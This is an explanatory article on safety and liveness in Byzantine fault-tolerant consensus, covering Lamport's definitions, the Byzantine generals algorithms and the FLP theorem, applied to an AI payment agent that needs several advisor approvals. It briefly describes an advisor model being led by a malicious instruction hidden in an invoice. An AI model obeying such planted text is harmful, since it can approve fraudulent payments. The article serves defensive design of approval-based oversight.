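# Safety and liveness in Byzantine fault-tolerant consensus, and what they mean for an AI agent that needs several approvals

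## What safety and liveness mean, and the agent that must satisfy both

In distributed computing, Byzantine fault-tolerant consensus is the problem of getting a group of computers to reach one decision even though some of them may send false or contradictory messages or stop responding. A safety property guarantees that the group never makes a wrong decision, and a liveness property guarantees that it doesn't wait forever for votes that never arrive. Much of the theory concerns how far a system can have both, and under what assumptions. The same question arises for an AI agent that has to collect approvals before it acts.

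Suppose an agent manages a company's payments. Before each payment, it sends the details to seven advisors, a mix of language models and people, and each one approves or rejects the payment. The agent pays only if at least k of the seven approve, where k is the approval threshold. Up to two advisors may be faulty, and nobody knows in advance which ones. In the field's notation, n = 7 is the number of participants (also called processes, nodes, replicas or generals in the papers), and f = 2 is the maximum number that the design assumes can be faulty.

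Asking one person before a risky step is already common. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), a survey of defences for agents built on large language models, found 15 production systems in which the agent can pause until a human decides. Requiring several approvals protects against one bad approver, but it also makes the agent easier to block, because each additional approval might fail to arrive.

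### Two kinds of requirement

Leslie Lamport brought the two terms into the study of programs. Lamport (1977), in *Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs*, described a safety property as one "which states that something will not happen" and a liveness property as one "which states that something must happen". He was extending Robert Floyd's work on single-process programs, where the goal is to prove that the program never stops with a wrong answer and that it does stop. Lamport (2024), in *A Retrospective of Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs*, recalled that few programs made of several cooperating processes are meant to stop, so he needed to describe more generally what a program is allowed to do and what it must eventually do.

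Lamport's worked example was a buffer with room for b messages. A producer process adds messages, a consumer process removes them, and the safety property is that the number in the buffer never drops below 0 or rises above b. He proved it with an invariant, a statement that is true at the start and that no single step of either process can make false. The proof covers even runs in which the producer takes every step and the consumer never moves. For liveness he had to exclude such runs, because a consumer that never gets a turn will never empty the buffer. Liveness therefore needs some assumption that the right participants get to move, while safety can hold regardless of which ones stop.

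Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*, made the distinction between safety and liveness exact. They treated an execution as an infinite sequence of states (a program that halts repeats its last state forever) and a property P as the set of executions that satisfy it.

- P is a safety property if every execution outside P has a finite opening stretch that no continuation can bring back into P.
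- P is a liveness property if every finite stretch $\alpha$ has some continuation $\beta$ such that $\alpha\beta$ is in P.

A breach of safety happens at an identifiable moment, and nothing that follows repairs it. No finite record can prove a breach of liveness. Even if a log shows that the agent has waited a year for one more approval, the agent may still eventually answer. *Quantitative safety and liveness* (Henzinger, Mazzocchi and Sarac, 2023) summarizes the classification as whether observing a finite prefix of a run can falsify the property.

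Many requirements, such as "the payment eventually goes out, and not before k approvals are in", combine safety and liveness. Alpern and Schneider proved that every property P can be split into a safety part and a liveness part. Their proof uses topology, but the argument is short without it. Let the safety part, $\bar{P}$, be the set of executions that never reach a point after which P can no longer be satisfied. Let the liveness part, L, contain every execution except those that are in $\bar{P}$ but outside P. The executions in both sets are then exactly those in P. After any finite stretch, either P can still be satisfied, and some continuation is in P, or it can't, and every continuation is outside $\bar{P}$. Both kinds of continuation are in L, so L is a liveness property. A specification for the agent therefore needs only safety and liveness clauses.

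### Five requirements on the agent

| Requirement | Kind | What a finite record can show |
|---|---|---|
| The agent never makes a payment that fewer than k advisors have approved | Safety | The log up to the payment shows too few approvals |
| The agent never both refuses and makes the same payment | Safety | The log shows both answers |
| Every request eventually gets an answer, payment or refusal | Liveness | No breach: the answer may still come |
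| If every non-faulty advisor approves, the agent eventually pays | Liveness | No breach: the payment may still come |
| Every request gets an answer within an hour | Safety | The hour is over and there is no answer |

Researchers already write safety and liveness requirements for AI agents. *Formalizing the Safety, Security, and Functional Properties of Agentic AI Systems* (2025) gives an example of each. Its safety property is that a transaction agent never executes an investment before a planning agent has calculated the risk, and its liveness property is that a user who submits a request eventually gets a final response. *Soteria* (2026), which enforces logical rules on an agent's tool calls, has a rule with the same form as the approval rule. It requires any call that cancels a reservation to come after a call that looks up the same reservation. Approvals must likewise be for the same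 payment that the agent makes, because a payment can change during approval. LangChain's approval interface, one of those discussed in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem*, lets a person edit an action before approving it. An edited payment is a new payment, so an approval that any of the seven advisors gave to the old version should not count towards it.

A simple gate between the agent and the bank can enforce a rule like this by counting approvals and blocking the payment if there are too few. In *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), Schneider characterised exactly which policies a mechanism can enforce by monitoring a running system. The gate doesn't need to predict the agent's behaviour, because it judges each action when the agent attempts it. *SoK* (2025), a survey of mismatches between what agents are allowed to do and how far they can be trusted,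 proves that no procedure can decide in advance, for an arbitrary agent, whether it will ever break a fixed set of permissions. The proof uses an agent that simulates another program and performs a forbidden deletion only if that program halts, so predicting the agent's behaviour would solve the halting problem.

However, blocking an agent's actions cannot provide liveness. *Provably Auditable and Safe LLM Agents from Human-Authored Ontologies* (2026) describes a supervising agent that enforces fixed invariants on every state change. The paper leaves liveness to a follow-up.

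The one-hour deadline requires something to happen, as a liveness property does, but it can be treated as a safety property if the clock is part of the system's state. The log at minute 60 then shows whether the agent answered in time, and a later answer can't undo a miss. Henzinger (1992) observed in *Sooner Is Safer Than Later* that "eventually" is a classical liveness requirement, while a response "within a certain amount of time" has many characteristics of safety. A gate can enforce some safety properties by blocking an action such as a payment, but it can't stop the clock, so the agent has to act to meet the deadline. A refusal counts as an answer, so as long as the agent is running, it can comply by refusing at minute 59.

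Either kind of requirement is easy to meet if the other is dropped. An agent that never does anything will never pay without approval, and *SoK* likewise lists "NULL agents" as always safe. In the table, though, the idle agent breaks one safety property, the deadline. An agent that refuses every request on arrival satisfies every row except the fourth. An agent that pays every request at once keeps nobody waiting and satisfies every row except the first. The difficulty is satisfying the first and fourth rows together. The agent must pay when the non-faulty advisors all approve, and never with fewer than k approvals, even though two advisors may behave arbitrarily.

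### What "safety" leaves out

Safety has a much narrower meaning here than in most talk about AI. It means keeping to a stated rule, which in this case is "no payment without k approvals". If k is 5 and five advisors approve a payment to a fraudster, the agent that pays has still kept its safety property, because the rule covers only the number of approvals.

Lamport, Shostak and Pease faced this problem in *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (1982), the founding paper on Byzantine faults. They imagined generals who must agree on a battle plan although some of them are traitors, and required that a few traitors should not be able to make the loyal generals adopt a bad plan. They did not define a bad plan, because they found the condition hard to formalize, and relied on robust voting instead. They argued that a few traitors can swing a majority vote only when the loyal generals are almost evenly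 split, "in which case neither decision could be called bad". This is a sensible argument about traitors, but it offers no protection against a payment that all the honest advisors misjudge.

### Faulty advisors

An advisor with a crash fault stops and sends nothing more, like a model whose server has gone down. An advisor with a Byzantine fault may do anything: approve every payment, reject every payment, stay silent, or tell the agent one thing and a fellow advisor another. Sending conflicting messages to different recipients is called equivocation. A fault can be Byzantine without the advisor being malicious, so the term covers both a language model that follows a malicious instruction hidden in an invoice and one with a bug that garbles its votes.

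*Consensus in the Presence of Partial Synchrony* (Dwork, Lynch and Stockmeyer, 1988) describes two kinds of fault between crashes and unrestricted Byzantine behaviour. A participant with an omission fault follows its instructions but loses some of the messages it sends or receives. An "authenticated" Byzantine participant can misbehave in any way except by forging another participant's signature. Since Byzantine behaviour includes silence, a design that tolerates two Byzantine advisors also tolerates two crashed ones. Setting f = 2 assumes that at most two advisors are faulty. If a third becomes faulty, the guarantees that depend on this assumption no longer hold.

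### Late answers, stalls and refusals

How long the agent should wait for a silent advisor depends on what its designer can assume about delays. A synchronous system has known upper limits on message delay and on how far participants' speeds can differ. If every working advisor's reply is certain to arrive within ten minutes, an advisor that is still silent at minute eleven must be faulty. An asynchronous system has no such limits. Messages eventually arrive, but any of them can take arbitrarily long. *Impossibility of Distributed Consensus with One Faulty Process* (Fischer, Lynch and Paterson, 1985) pointed out that under these conditions no process can tell whether another has died or is just running very slowly.

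Dwork and her colleagues introduced partial synchrony as a model between the synchronous and asynchronous ones. It has two versions. In one, a limit on delay exists but nobody knows it. In the other, the limit is known but holds only after some unknown moment, called the global stabilization time. Roughgarden (2021), in *Foundations of Blockchains*, defends the second version as a fair picture of the internet, where outages and attacks are bound to happen but do end. Dwork and her colleagues rejected the simpler approach of guessing a limit and counting anyone who misses it as faulty, because if the guess is too low, all the participants could soon count as faulty. The payment agent would soon have this problem. With a ten-minute limit, three human advisors who miss it because they are in the same meeting would count as faulty, which exceeds f = 2.

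An agent stalls if it waits forever, and it refuses if it decides not to act. The two can look the same from outside, because no money moves in either case, but a stall never produces an answer. Suppose there are seven advisors and k is 5. After three rejections the agent can refuse at once, because at most four approvals are possible. Now suppose that four advisors approve, one rejects and two have not replied. The agent has too few approvals to pay and too few rejections to refuse, so it stalls if the last two never reply.

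The agent can avoid stalling by setting a timer and refusing the payment if the timer expires. "The Byzantine Generals Problem" (1982) uses a similar default, in which a lieutenant who receives no order retreats. It explicitly assumes that the absence of a message can be detected, which is possible when there is a known limit on delay. Without such a limit, the payment agent can still use a timer, but it will sometimes refuse a payment that all five honest advisors approved because a reply was late. It then no longer satisfies the fourth row of the table, but it still satisfies the first. If the agent instead counted silence as approval, it could pay on approvals that nobody gave.

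### Consensus

A lone agent can refuse on a timer without contradicting anyone. A group whose members each decide for themselves has less freedom. A slow network may deliver five approvals in time to one member and only four to another, so that one of them pays and the other refuses. Consensus is the problem of ruling this out. Each participant starts with an input value, and in Roughgarden's formulation a protocol has to provide three things:

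- Termination: every non-faulty participant eventually decides.
- Agreement: all non-faulty participants decide the same value.
- Validity: if all non-faulty participants start with the same value, they decide that value.

Agreement and validity are safety properties, and termination is a liveness property. Validity excludes a group that always refuses, which would otherwise satisfy agreement and terminate immediately. Fischer and colleagues excluded such a group with a weaker condition, which requires only that both values be possible outcomes.

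Any violation of safety happens at a definite moment. Dwork and her colleagues showed that, as a result, a protocol that achieves consensus whenever the network eventually settles down can never violate agreement or validity, even on a network that never settles. If it did, the network could settle just after the violation, and the protocol would already have failed in a run where it should have succeeded. So the usual goal under partial synchrony, as Roughgarden states it, is safety always and liveness eventually.

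Theorems about consensus do not automatically apply to the payment agent, because it decides alone and its advisors need not agree among themselves. For groups that must agree, Fischer and colleagues proved that no deterministic protocol can guarantee consensus in an asynchronous system if even one participant may crash. Lamport and colleagues proved that with unsigned messages, even in a synchronous system, agreement requires n > 3f, where n is the number of participants and f the number that are faulty. A group with two faulty participants therefore needs at least seven in total.

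## The Byzantine generals problem: why agreement needs more than two-thirds honest

The rule that n must exceed 3f came out of work on SIFT, a fault-tolerant aircraft-control computer that a team at the research institute SRI International was developing in the late 1970s. SIFT ran on several processors, which had to agree on the time, sensor readings and the results of diagnostic tests. In *Reaching Agreement in the Presence of Faults*, Pease, Shostak and Lamport (1980) admitted that the team had at first "naively assumed" that simple majority votes would be enough. Lamport later recalled in a note on the paper that most people thought three processors could reach agreement even if one of them was faulty.

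A small example shows why they can't. Suppose three processors synchronize their clocks by taking the middle of the three readings, so that one extreme value can't skew the result. The two working processors have clocks at 12:01 and 12:02. The faulty one reports 12:00 to the first and 12:03 to the second. The first takes the middle of 12:00, 12:01 and 12:02, which is 12:01. The second takes the middle of 12:01, 12:02 and 12:03, which is 12:02. Each keeps the time it started with, and the faulty processor can do the same thing at every later attempt. It prevents agreement by equivocating, or reporting different times to the two processors. If it had reported the same wrong time to both, they would have picked the same middle value.

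A component can equivocate without malice, and even without sending separate messages. Lamport and colleagues considered having every processor read an input from the same wire. They pointed out that a faulty unit can still send a marginal signal, which some processors read as 0 and others as 1. A language model can do something similar if two members of a group ask it about the same payment and it happens to approve the payment for one and reject it for the other.

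Pease and colleagues therefore required more than a vote. Under their condition, which they called interactive consistency, every working processor must end up with the same list of n values, one for each processor, and the values for working processors must be correct. The entry for a faulty processor can be anything, as long as it is the same on every list. The processors can then apply any rule to the list, such as an average or a majority, and all get the same result.

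Lamport turned the problem into a story because he had seen how much attention a puzzle about philosophers at a dining table attracted. In his note on the paper by Lamport and colleagues, he recalled that the generals were Albanian until a colleague, Jack Goldberg, pointed out that there were Albanians who might object. In the published version, a commanding general sends an order, "attack" or "retreat", to n − 1 lieutenants. Up to f of the n generals are traitors, and the commander may be one of them. A solution has to meet two conditions:

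- IC1: All loyal lieutenants obey the same order.
- IC2: If the commander is loyal, every loyal lieutenant obeys the order he sends.

If the commander is loyal, IC1 follows from IC2. IC1 matters only when the commander is a traitor, and then the loyal lieutenants may follow either order as long as they all follow the same one. To vote as a group, the n generals run the procedure n times, each acting once as commander to announce his own vote. All the loyal generals then have the same list of votes and count it the same way.

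### Three generals and one traitor

Three generals can't solve this problem if one of them may be a traitor. Lamport and colleagues explained why by comparing two situations in which the lieutenants tell each other what order they received.

| Traitor | What happened | Lieutenant 1 hears from the commander | Lieutenant 1 hears from Lieutenant 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lieutenant 2 | The commander ordered both lieutenants to attack, and Lieutenant 2 lies about his order | Attack | "He told me to retreat" |
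| The commander | The commander ordered Lieutenant 1 to attack and Lieutenant 2 to retreat | Attack | "He told me to retreat" |

Lieutenant 1 receives the same messages in both rows. He knows one of the other two is a traitor, but not which one. In the first row the commander is loyal, so IC2 requires Lieutenant 1 to attack. Since he can't tell the rows apart, he has to attack in the second row too.

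In the second row, the commander has told Lieutenant 2 to retreat, and Lieutenant 1 truthfully reports an order to attack. Lieutenant 2 would receive the same messages if a loyal commander had ordered a retreat and Lieutenant 1 were lying, and in that case IC2 would require him to retreat. He can't tell the two cases apart, so he retreats while Lieutenant 1 attacks, which violates IC1.

After giving this argument, Lamport and colleagues warned readers "to be very suspicious of such nonrigorous reasoning", because they had seen equally plausible "proofs" of false results. The argument covers only one exchange of reports, but another protocol might use a hundred rounds of questions and cross-checks. A proof has to rule out every possible protocol. Pease and colleagues had already given one that holds even for an infinite number of rounds. It defines three complete histories of who told whom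 what, including reports of reports to any depth, and shows that the working processors can't tell them apart where agreement would require it.

### The ring argument

Fischer, Lynch and Merritt found a shorter proof in *Easy impossibility proofs for distributed consensus problems* (1986). Roughgarden presents it for a commander and two lieutenants in *Foundations of Blockchains Lecture #3* (2021).

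Suppose that a protocol does exist for a commander A and lieutenants B and C, and that it meets both conditions whichever one of the three is a traitor. A protocol is only a program, so anyone can install it on six machines, two for each role, and connect them in a ring:

A – B – C′ – A′ – B′ – C – (back to A)

Each machine has two neighbours in the roles the protocol requires. B, for example, has a commander on one side and a C on the other, so it can't detect that it is in a ring of six. A starts with the order "retreat" and A′ with the order "attack". All six machines then run the protocol faithfully.

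Nobody designed the protocol for six machines, so there is no guarantee about the ring as a whole. But three pairs of neighbours are each in a position that can also arise in a real group of three:

1. A and B. Imagine a real group in which A and B are loyal and C is a traitor. C privately runs the programs of the other four machines in the ring. It sends A whatever the machine C would send, and sends B whatever C′ would send. A and B then receive exactly the messages that they receive in the ring. The loyal commander ordered a retreat, so by IC2 B retreats.
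2. C′ and A′. Here B is the traitor and runs the other four machines. The loyal commander ordered an attack, so by IC2 C′ attacks.
3. B and C′. Here the commander is the traitor and runs the other four machines. Both lieutenants are loyal, so by IC1 B and C′ do the same thing.

In the ring, B must retreat and C′ must attack, but both must also do the same thing. This is a contradiction, so the protocol can't exist. Extra rounds don't help, because the traitor's simulated machines can keep replying in every round.

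Random choices don't help much either. The three requirements can't all hold in the same run of the ring, so their probabilities of failing add up to at least 1, and at least one requirement fails a third of the time or more. *Crusader Agreement with ≤ 1/3 Error is Impossible for n ≤ 3f* (2021), a post on the research blog Decentralized Thoughts, extends the result to a weaker goal, in which loyal participants may end up undecided as long as no two of them decide on opposite values. This goal is also impossible in the ring, because IC2 alone makes B retreat and C′ attack. Letting members abstain therefore doesn't lower the number a group needs.

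The traitor prevents agreement by imitating loyal participants. *Byzantine Agreement is Impossible for n ≤ 3f* (2019), an earlier post on the same blog, says the bound applies whenever the adversary can simulate n + f participants, which is four machines in the ring argument. Signatures prevent this simulation if each participant has a secret key and everyone knows which key belongs to whom. Proof of work, in which Bitcoin's participants compete to solve computational puzzles, prevents it by making each simulated participant require a lot of computation. Bitcoin's protocol can therefore withstand more than a third of its participants being corrupt, even without a trusted list of keys.

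### From three generals to any number

The result for three generals extends to larger groups because one general can play the part of several. Suppose a protocol let six generals cope with two traitors. Three generals could then run it by each playing two of the six characters. If one of the three were a traitor, at most two of the characters would be traitors, and the protocol would still work. The characters played by loyal lieutenants would all obey the same order, and the lieutenants could obey it too. Three generals would then have coped with one traitor, which is impossible.

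The same argument works whenever n is at most 3f, because three generals can then divide the n characters so that nobody plays more than f. It fails with seven characters and two traitors, because one of the three generals would have to play at least three characters. If he were the traitor, there would be more traitors than the two the protocol is designed to tolerate.

Lamport and colleagues showed that approximate agreement is just as hard as exact agreement. Suppose the lieutenants only have to attack within ten minutes of each other, and within ten minutes of the time a loyal commander orders. If three generals could manage this with one traitor, they could also solve the original problem. The commander would send 1:00 to mean "attack" and 2:00 to mean "retreat". A lieutenant whose resulting attack time was 1:10 or earlier would attack, and one whose time was 1:50 or later would retreat.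 A lieutenant with a time in between would ask the other one and copy his decision, or retreat if the other was undecided too. If the commander is the traitor, both lieutenants are loyal and their times are at most ten minutes apart, so one can't choose "attack" while the other chooses "retreat".

### The oral-message algorithm

Agreement becomes possible with four generals, one of whom is a traitor. Robert Shostak found the first solution, and Marshall Pease generalized it to any number of traitors. The simpler version by Lamport and colleagues is called OM(m), where m is the number of traitors it must withstand. "OM" stands for "oral messages", whose contents the sender entirely controls. A general who receives an oral message can't prove its contents to anyone else.

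OM(1) has three steps:

1. The commander sends an order to each of the three lieutenants.
2. Each lieutenant tells the other two what order he received.
3. Each lieutenant obeys the majority of the three orders he now has, one from the commander and two from the other lieutenants. If there is no majority, he retreats.

The table shows two runs. In the first, a loyal commander orders an attack, and Lieutenant 3 is a traitor who reports an order to retreat. In the second, the commander is the traitor and orders Lieutenants 1 and 3 to attack and Lieutenant 2 to retreat.

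| Traitor | Loyal lieutenant | Order from the commander | Reports from the other lieutenants | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lieutenant 3 | 1 | Attack | Attack (from 2), retreat (from 3) | Attack |
| Lieutenant 3 | 2 | Attack | Attack (from 1), retreat (from 3) | Attack |
| Commander | 1 | Attack | Retreat (from 2), attack (from 3) | Attack |
| Commander | 2 | Retreat | Attack (from 1), attack (from 3) | Attack |
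| Commander | 3 | Attack | Attack (from 1), retreat (from 2) | Attack |

In the first run, the traitor is outvoted two to one. In the second run, the commander is the only traitor, so the lieutenants report truthfully and all end up with the same three orders. Lieutenant 2 attacks even though his own order was to retreat. With three generals, Lieutenant 1 had one "attack" and one "retreat" and no third order to break the tie.

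Two traitors among seven generals can defeat a single round of reports. Suppose the commander and Lieutenant 6 are traitors. The commander orders Lieutenants 1, 2 and 3 to attack and Lieutenants 4 and 5 to retreat. Lieutenant 6 then tells Lieutenant 1 that he received the order "attack", and tells Lieutenant 2 that he received "retreat". Lieutenant 1 counts four attacks against two retreats, so he attacks. Lieutenant 2 counts three against three, so he retreats.

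Lieutenant 6 has equivocated in his report, just as the commander did in his order. OM(2) handles this by treating every report as an order. Each of the six lieutenants acts as the commander in a separate run of OM(1) to tell the other five what he heard. Each lieutenant then takes the majority of the results. In general, OM(m) uses OM(m − 1) for its reports, down to OM(0), in which lieutenants accept what the commander sends.

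In the first of two cases for seven generals, the commander is a traitor, so at most one of the six lieutenants is too. Six is more than three times one, so OM(1) gives all the loyal lieutenants the same version of every report, including Lieutenant 6's. They take the majority of identical lists and so reach the same decision, as IC1 requires.

If the commander is loyal, both traitors may be among the six lieutenants, which is too many for OM(1) to guarantee IC1. But the loyal lieutenants only need each other's reports to arrive correctly, which is IC2. Lamport and colleagues proved that OM(m) satisfies IC2 against k traitors whenever there are more than 2k + m generals. Here 2k + m is 5 and each run has six generals, so the four loyal lieutenants' reports arrive correctly and outvote the other two. The general proof repeats these two steps for each value of m.

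The algorithm needs a great many messages. The commander sends n − 1, each lieutenant then reports to n − 2 others, and every further round multiplies the number again. For f traitors the total is

$$(n-1) + (n-1)(n-2) + \dots + (n-1)(n-2)\cdots(n-f-1).$$

| Traitors (f) | Generals (n = 3f + 1) | Rounds | Messages for one order |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 2 | 9 |
| 2 | 7 | 3 | 156 |
| 3 | 10 | 4 | 3,609 |
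| 4 | 13 | 5 | 108,384 |

If all seven generals announce a vote in this way, they send 7 × 156 = 1,092 messages.

Later algorithms need much less communication. Dolev and Strong, in *Polynomial Algorithms for Multiple Processor Agreement*, gave algorithms whose message count grows only polynomially, both with and without signatures. Dolev, Fischer and colleagues, in *An efficient algorithm for byzantine agreement without authentication*, gave an algorithm that needs 2f + 3 rounds and on the order of f³ log f bits for 3f + 1 participants. The number of rounds is harder to reduce. Dolev and Strong proved that an algorithm that tolerates f faults can't always finish in fewer than f + 1 rounds, whatever information the participants exchange.

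### Missing messages and the order to retreat

OM(m) relies on three assumptions about messages:

- A1: Every message that a general sends arrives unaltered.
- A2: The receiver of a message knows who sent it.
- A3: A general can detect that a message is missing.

Real communication lines break, which violates A1. Lamport and colleagues noted that a broken line between two processors looks the same as a fault in one of them, so f has to cover both broken lines and broken processors. A2 prevents a traitor from posing as several generals and voting several times. To satisfy A2, Lamport and colleagues recommended fixed lines, because the nodes in a switching network can also be faulty. If the seven advisors from the payment example talked to each other through a shared chat server, the server could alter or misattribute any of their messages, and a limit of two faulty advisors would not cover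 that.

A3 matters most for liveness, because it lets the lieutenants use the default order, "retreat", when a traitor stays silent. Suppose a traitorous commander in OM(1) orders Lieutenants 2 and 3 to attack and sends nothing to Lieutenant 1. Lieutenant 1 records "retreat" and reports it to the other two. All three then have two attacks and one retreat, so they all attack. The proof would also work with "attack" as the default, provided everyone used it.

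The timeout that detects a missing message requires clocks that roughly agree, as well as a known limit on delay. Let μ be the longest time a message can take to produce and deliver, and τ the largest difference between two working clocks. If a working general is required to start a message at time T on its own clock, the message will arrive by T + μ + τ on the receiver's clock. With a ten-minute limit on delay and clocks that differ by at most a minute, a report that a general must start at 12:00 will arrive by 12:11. If it hasn't arrived by then, the sender is faulty.

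Clocks drift, so the generals have to keep resynchronizing them, even though some generals may lie about the time. Lamport and colleagues wrote that this is as hard as the generals problem. They also reported, without giving the proof, that synchronized clocks or something equivalent are necessary. If messages can arrive arbitrarily quickly and the generals have only unsynchronized timers, no algorithm works, even if traitors can do nothing worse than fail to send messages.

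### Signed messages

Traitors get much of their power because nobody can prove what anyone else said. Lamport and colleagues therefore added a fourth assumption, A4, that nobody can forge a loyal general's signature or alter his signed message without detection, and that anyone can check a signature. Traitors may still forge each other's signatures.

Signed orders are enough for three generals to cope with one traitor. If the commander is loyal and orders an attack, Lieutenant 2 can no longer claim that the order was to retreat, because he would need a signed order that doesn't exist. If the commander is the traitor and equivocates, signing "attack" for one lieutenant and "retreat" for the other, the lieutenants show each other their orders. Both now have two contradictory orders with the commander's signature, which proves that he is a traitor. They follow the same rule, such as "retreat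 if the orders conflict", so they do the same thing.

With more traitors the lieutenants need more rounds, because a traitor can hold back a signed order and reveal it late. The algorithm, SM(m), handles this by having every lieutenant add his signature to an order before passing it on. An order that arrives in round r counts only if it has r different signatures.

Suppose that, of four generals, the commander and Lieutenant 3 are traitors. The commander sends a signed "attack" order to Lieutenants 1 and 2, and secretly gives Lieutenant 3 a signed "retreat" order. If Lieutenant 3 shows the retreat order to Lieutenant 1 in round 2, Lieutenant 1 signs it and passes it to Lieutenant 2 in round 3. If Lieutenant 3 waits until round 3, Lieutenant 1 ignores it, because an order arriving then needs three signatures and the traitors can supply only two. The third would have to come from a loyal lieutenant,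 who would already have sent the order to everyone. With f traitors, the generals need f + 1 rounds, because an order with f + 1 signatures must have at least one from a loyal general.

With signatures, loyal generals can agree however many traitors there are. According to Decentralized Thoughts (2019), Dolev and Strong showed in 1983 that in a synchronous network with signatures, one participant can broadcast a value to n participants, of whom any number f < n are faulty, in f + 1 rounds and with on the order of n²f words of communication. If five of seven generals are traitors, the two loyal ones will still do the same thing. Lamport and colleagues showed that signatures also allow a sparser network, in which the loyal generals need only be connected among themselves. Their extension of the oral algorithm to incomplete networks still needs a direct line between every pair when there are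 only 3f + 1 generals.

However, a group in which every member starts with its own vote still needs a loyal majority. Suppose that half the members are faulty and behave like loyal members who started with "reject", while the loyal half all started with "approve". The validity condition for consensus requires the loyal half to decide "approve". With the roles reversed, a loyal half that started with "reject" must decide "reject". Now suppose that everyone is loyal, but half started with "approve" and half with "reject". Each half sees just what it saw before, so the two halves decide differently. Signatures don't help, because nobody has forged anything. A voting group therefore needs n to be at least 2f + 1, the number Lamport also gives in his note on the 1980 paper. With signatures and known limits on delay, a voting group of seven can tolerate three faulty members, compared with two without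 signatures. The protocols in *Synchronous Byzantine Agreement with Expected O(1) Rounds* tolerate this maximum and take ten rounds on average if the adversary must choose the faulty members in advance.

The required strength of the signatures depends on the kind of fault. Lamport complained in the same note that engineers rejected signed algorithms because they thought real digital signatures took too much computation. A simple check is enough against random malfunctions. "The Byzantine Generals Problem" suggests, for example, multiplying the message by a secret odd number and keeping the remainder after dividing by a power of two. A malicious participant could copy an old signature, so each message also needs a sequence number. Otherwise a faulty member of the payment group could reuse a colleague's approval of last month's invoice to support an identical payment this month.

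Against an intelligent attacker, A4 depends on cryptography, and nobody can guarantee that a scheme will stay unbroken. Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said in a joint statement in December 2026 that they had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They did not name the algorithms, and they said the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public and do not affect the newer US post-quantum standards. If attackers could forge a group's signatures, the ring argument would apply again and the group would need more than 3f members.

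Signatures do not remove the need for A3. Suppose a traitorous commander signs "attack" for Lieutenant 1 and "retreat" for Lieutenant 2, and the network delays Lieutenant 2's message to Lieutenant 1 past the deadline. Lieutenant 1 has seen only "attack", so he attacks, while Lieutenant 2 has seen both orders, so he retreats. The late message breaks IC1 even though every signature is valid and only the commander is a traitor. On networks where delays can exceed any deadline for an unknown length of time, even signed protocols need n > 3f.

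## Why one silent participant can prevent a decision forever: the FLP theorem

Michael Fischer, Nancy Lynch and Michael Paterson proved that in an asynchronous system, where message delays have no limit, no deterministic protocol can guarantee consensus if even one participant may crash. This is true however many participants there are. Researchers call the theorem FLP, after the three surnames. According to The Paper Trail's *A Brief Tour of FLP Impossibility*, the theorem settled a dispute that had lasted five to ten years, and the paper later won the Dijkstra award for influential work in distributed computing.

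Very little goes wrong in the theorem's setting. Participants may crash, but they don't lie. The network delivers every message correctly and exactly once, though possibly out of order. A participant can send a message to everyone in a single step, so a crash can't cut a broadcast short. The protocol counts as successful even if only one participant ever decides. Signatures allowed three generals to cope with one traitor, but Roughgarden notes that they make no difference here, because a crashed participant doesn't lie.

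A participant is deterministic if its behaviour depends only on its own input and the messages it has received so far. It can't make random choices, and it shares no clock with the others.

If no participant could crash, consensus would be easy even in an asynchronous system. The participants would send each other their inputs, wait for all n inputs, and apply the same rule to the same list. But if one participant may crash, the others can't require every input before deciding, because they might wait forever.

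### A vote among three participants

Suppose P, Q and R each keep a copy of a payment ledger. They vote on whether to record a payment, and all three copies must end up the same. Since one of them may crash, each must be able to proceed after hearing from only one of the other two.

Agreement can fail if each participant combines its own vote with the first one it receives and records the payment only if both are "yes". If P and Q vote yes and R votes no, P may hear from Q first and record the payment, while R hears from P first and discards it.

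A more careful protocol works in rounds of two steps:

1. Each participant sends its current vote to the other two and waits for one vote to arrive. If that vote matches its own, it proposes that value. Otherwise it proposes nothing.
2. Each participant tells the other two what it proposed, if anything, and waits for one such message. If it now has two proposals for the same value, counting its own, it decides that value. If it has one proposal, it votes for that value in the next round. If it has none, it votes no in the next round.

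Participants ignore messages that arrive too late for their step, and they keep taking part after they decide. Michael Ben-Or published a protocol with these steps in 1983, except that his participants flip a coin when the participants here would default to "no".

This protocol never breaks agreement. A proposal needs two matching votes out of three, so all the proposals in one round are for the same value. If anyone decides yes, at least two participants have proposed yes. Everyone else then receives at least one of those proposals and votes yes in the next round, so no other decision is possible there.

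However, the three may never decide at all. Suppose that P and Q vote yes, R votes no, and the messages arrive in this order:

| Participant | Vote | First vote to arrive | Proposes | First proposal message to arrive | Next vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | Yes | Yes, from Q | Yes | Nothing, from R | Yes |
| Q | Yes | No, from R | Nothing | Yes, from P | Yes |
| R | No | Yes, from P | Nothing | Nothing, from Q | No |

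The round ends with the votes it started with, and this can happen in every later round, even though every message arrives and nobody has crashed. If one of the three had crashed at the start, the other two would have decided within two rounds.

A designer could remove this particular loop by changing the default or using the late messages. The theorem shows that any such repair either leaves another endless run or breaks agreement or validity.

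### A starting point where both outcomes are possible

The proof follows a protocol from one configuration to the next. A configuration consists of every participant's internal state and all the messages not yet delivered. In each step, one participant receives a message, or checks and finds none, and then may send messages. Because the participants are deterministic, the starting votes and the order of these steps determine everything that happens.

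A configuration is bivalent if both decisions are still possible from it. If only one is possible, the configuration is univalent, either "yes-valent" or "no-valent". The participants may not yet know that it is univalent. Once anyone has decided, the configuration must be univalent, because nobody else may decide differently. A run that stays bivalent forever therefore never reaches a decision.

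Fischer and colleagues assumed that some protocol does achieve consensus despite one crash, and looked for such a run. They first showed that at least one starting configuration is bivalent. With three participants, put four sets of starting votes in a row, changing one vote at a time:

no, no, no → yes, no, no → yes, yes, no → yes, yes, yes

Validity makes the configuration at the left end no-valent and the one at the right end yes-valent. If none of the four were bivalent, a no-valent configuration would stand next to a yes-valent one somewhere in the row. Suppose these are the middle two, which differ only in Q's vote. If Q crashes before it does anything, P and R still have to decide, and they cannot learn how Q would have voted. They therefore make the same decision in both cases, which contradicts the assumption that one configuration can lead only to "no" and the other only to "yes".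 So some configuration in the row is bivalent. The argument works for any number of participants.

In the example protocol, "yes, yes, no" is bivalent because the group decides yes if P and Q hear from each other first, and no if Q stays silent.

### Delivering a message without deciding the outcome

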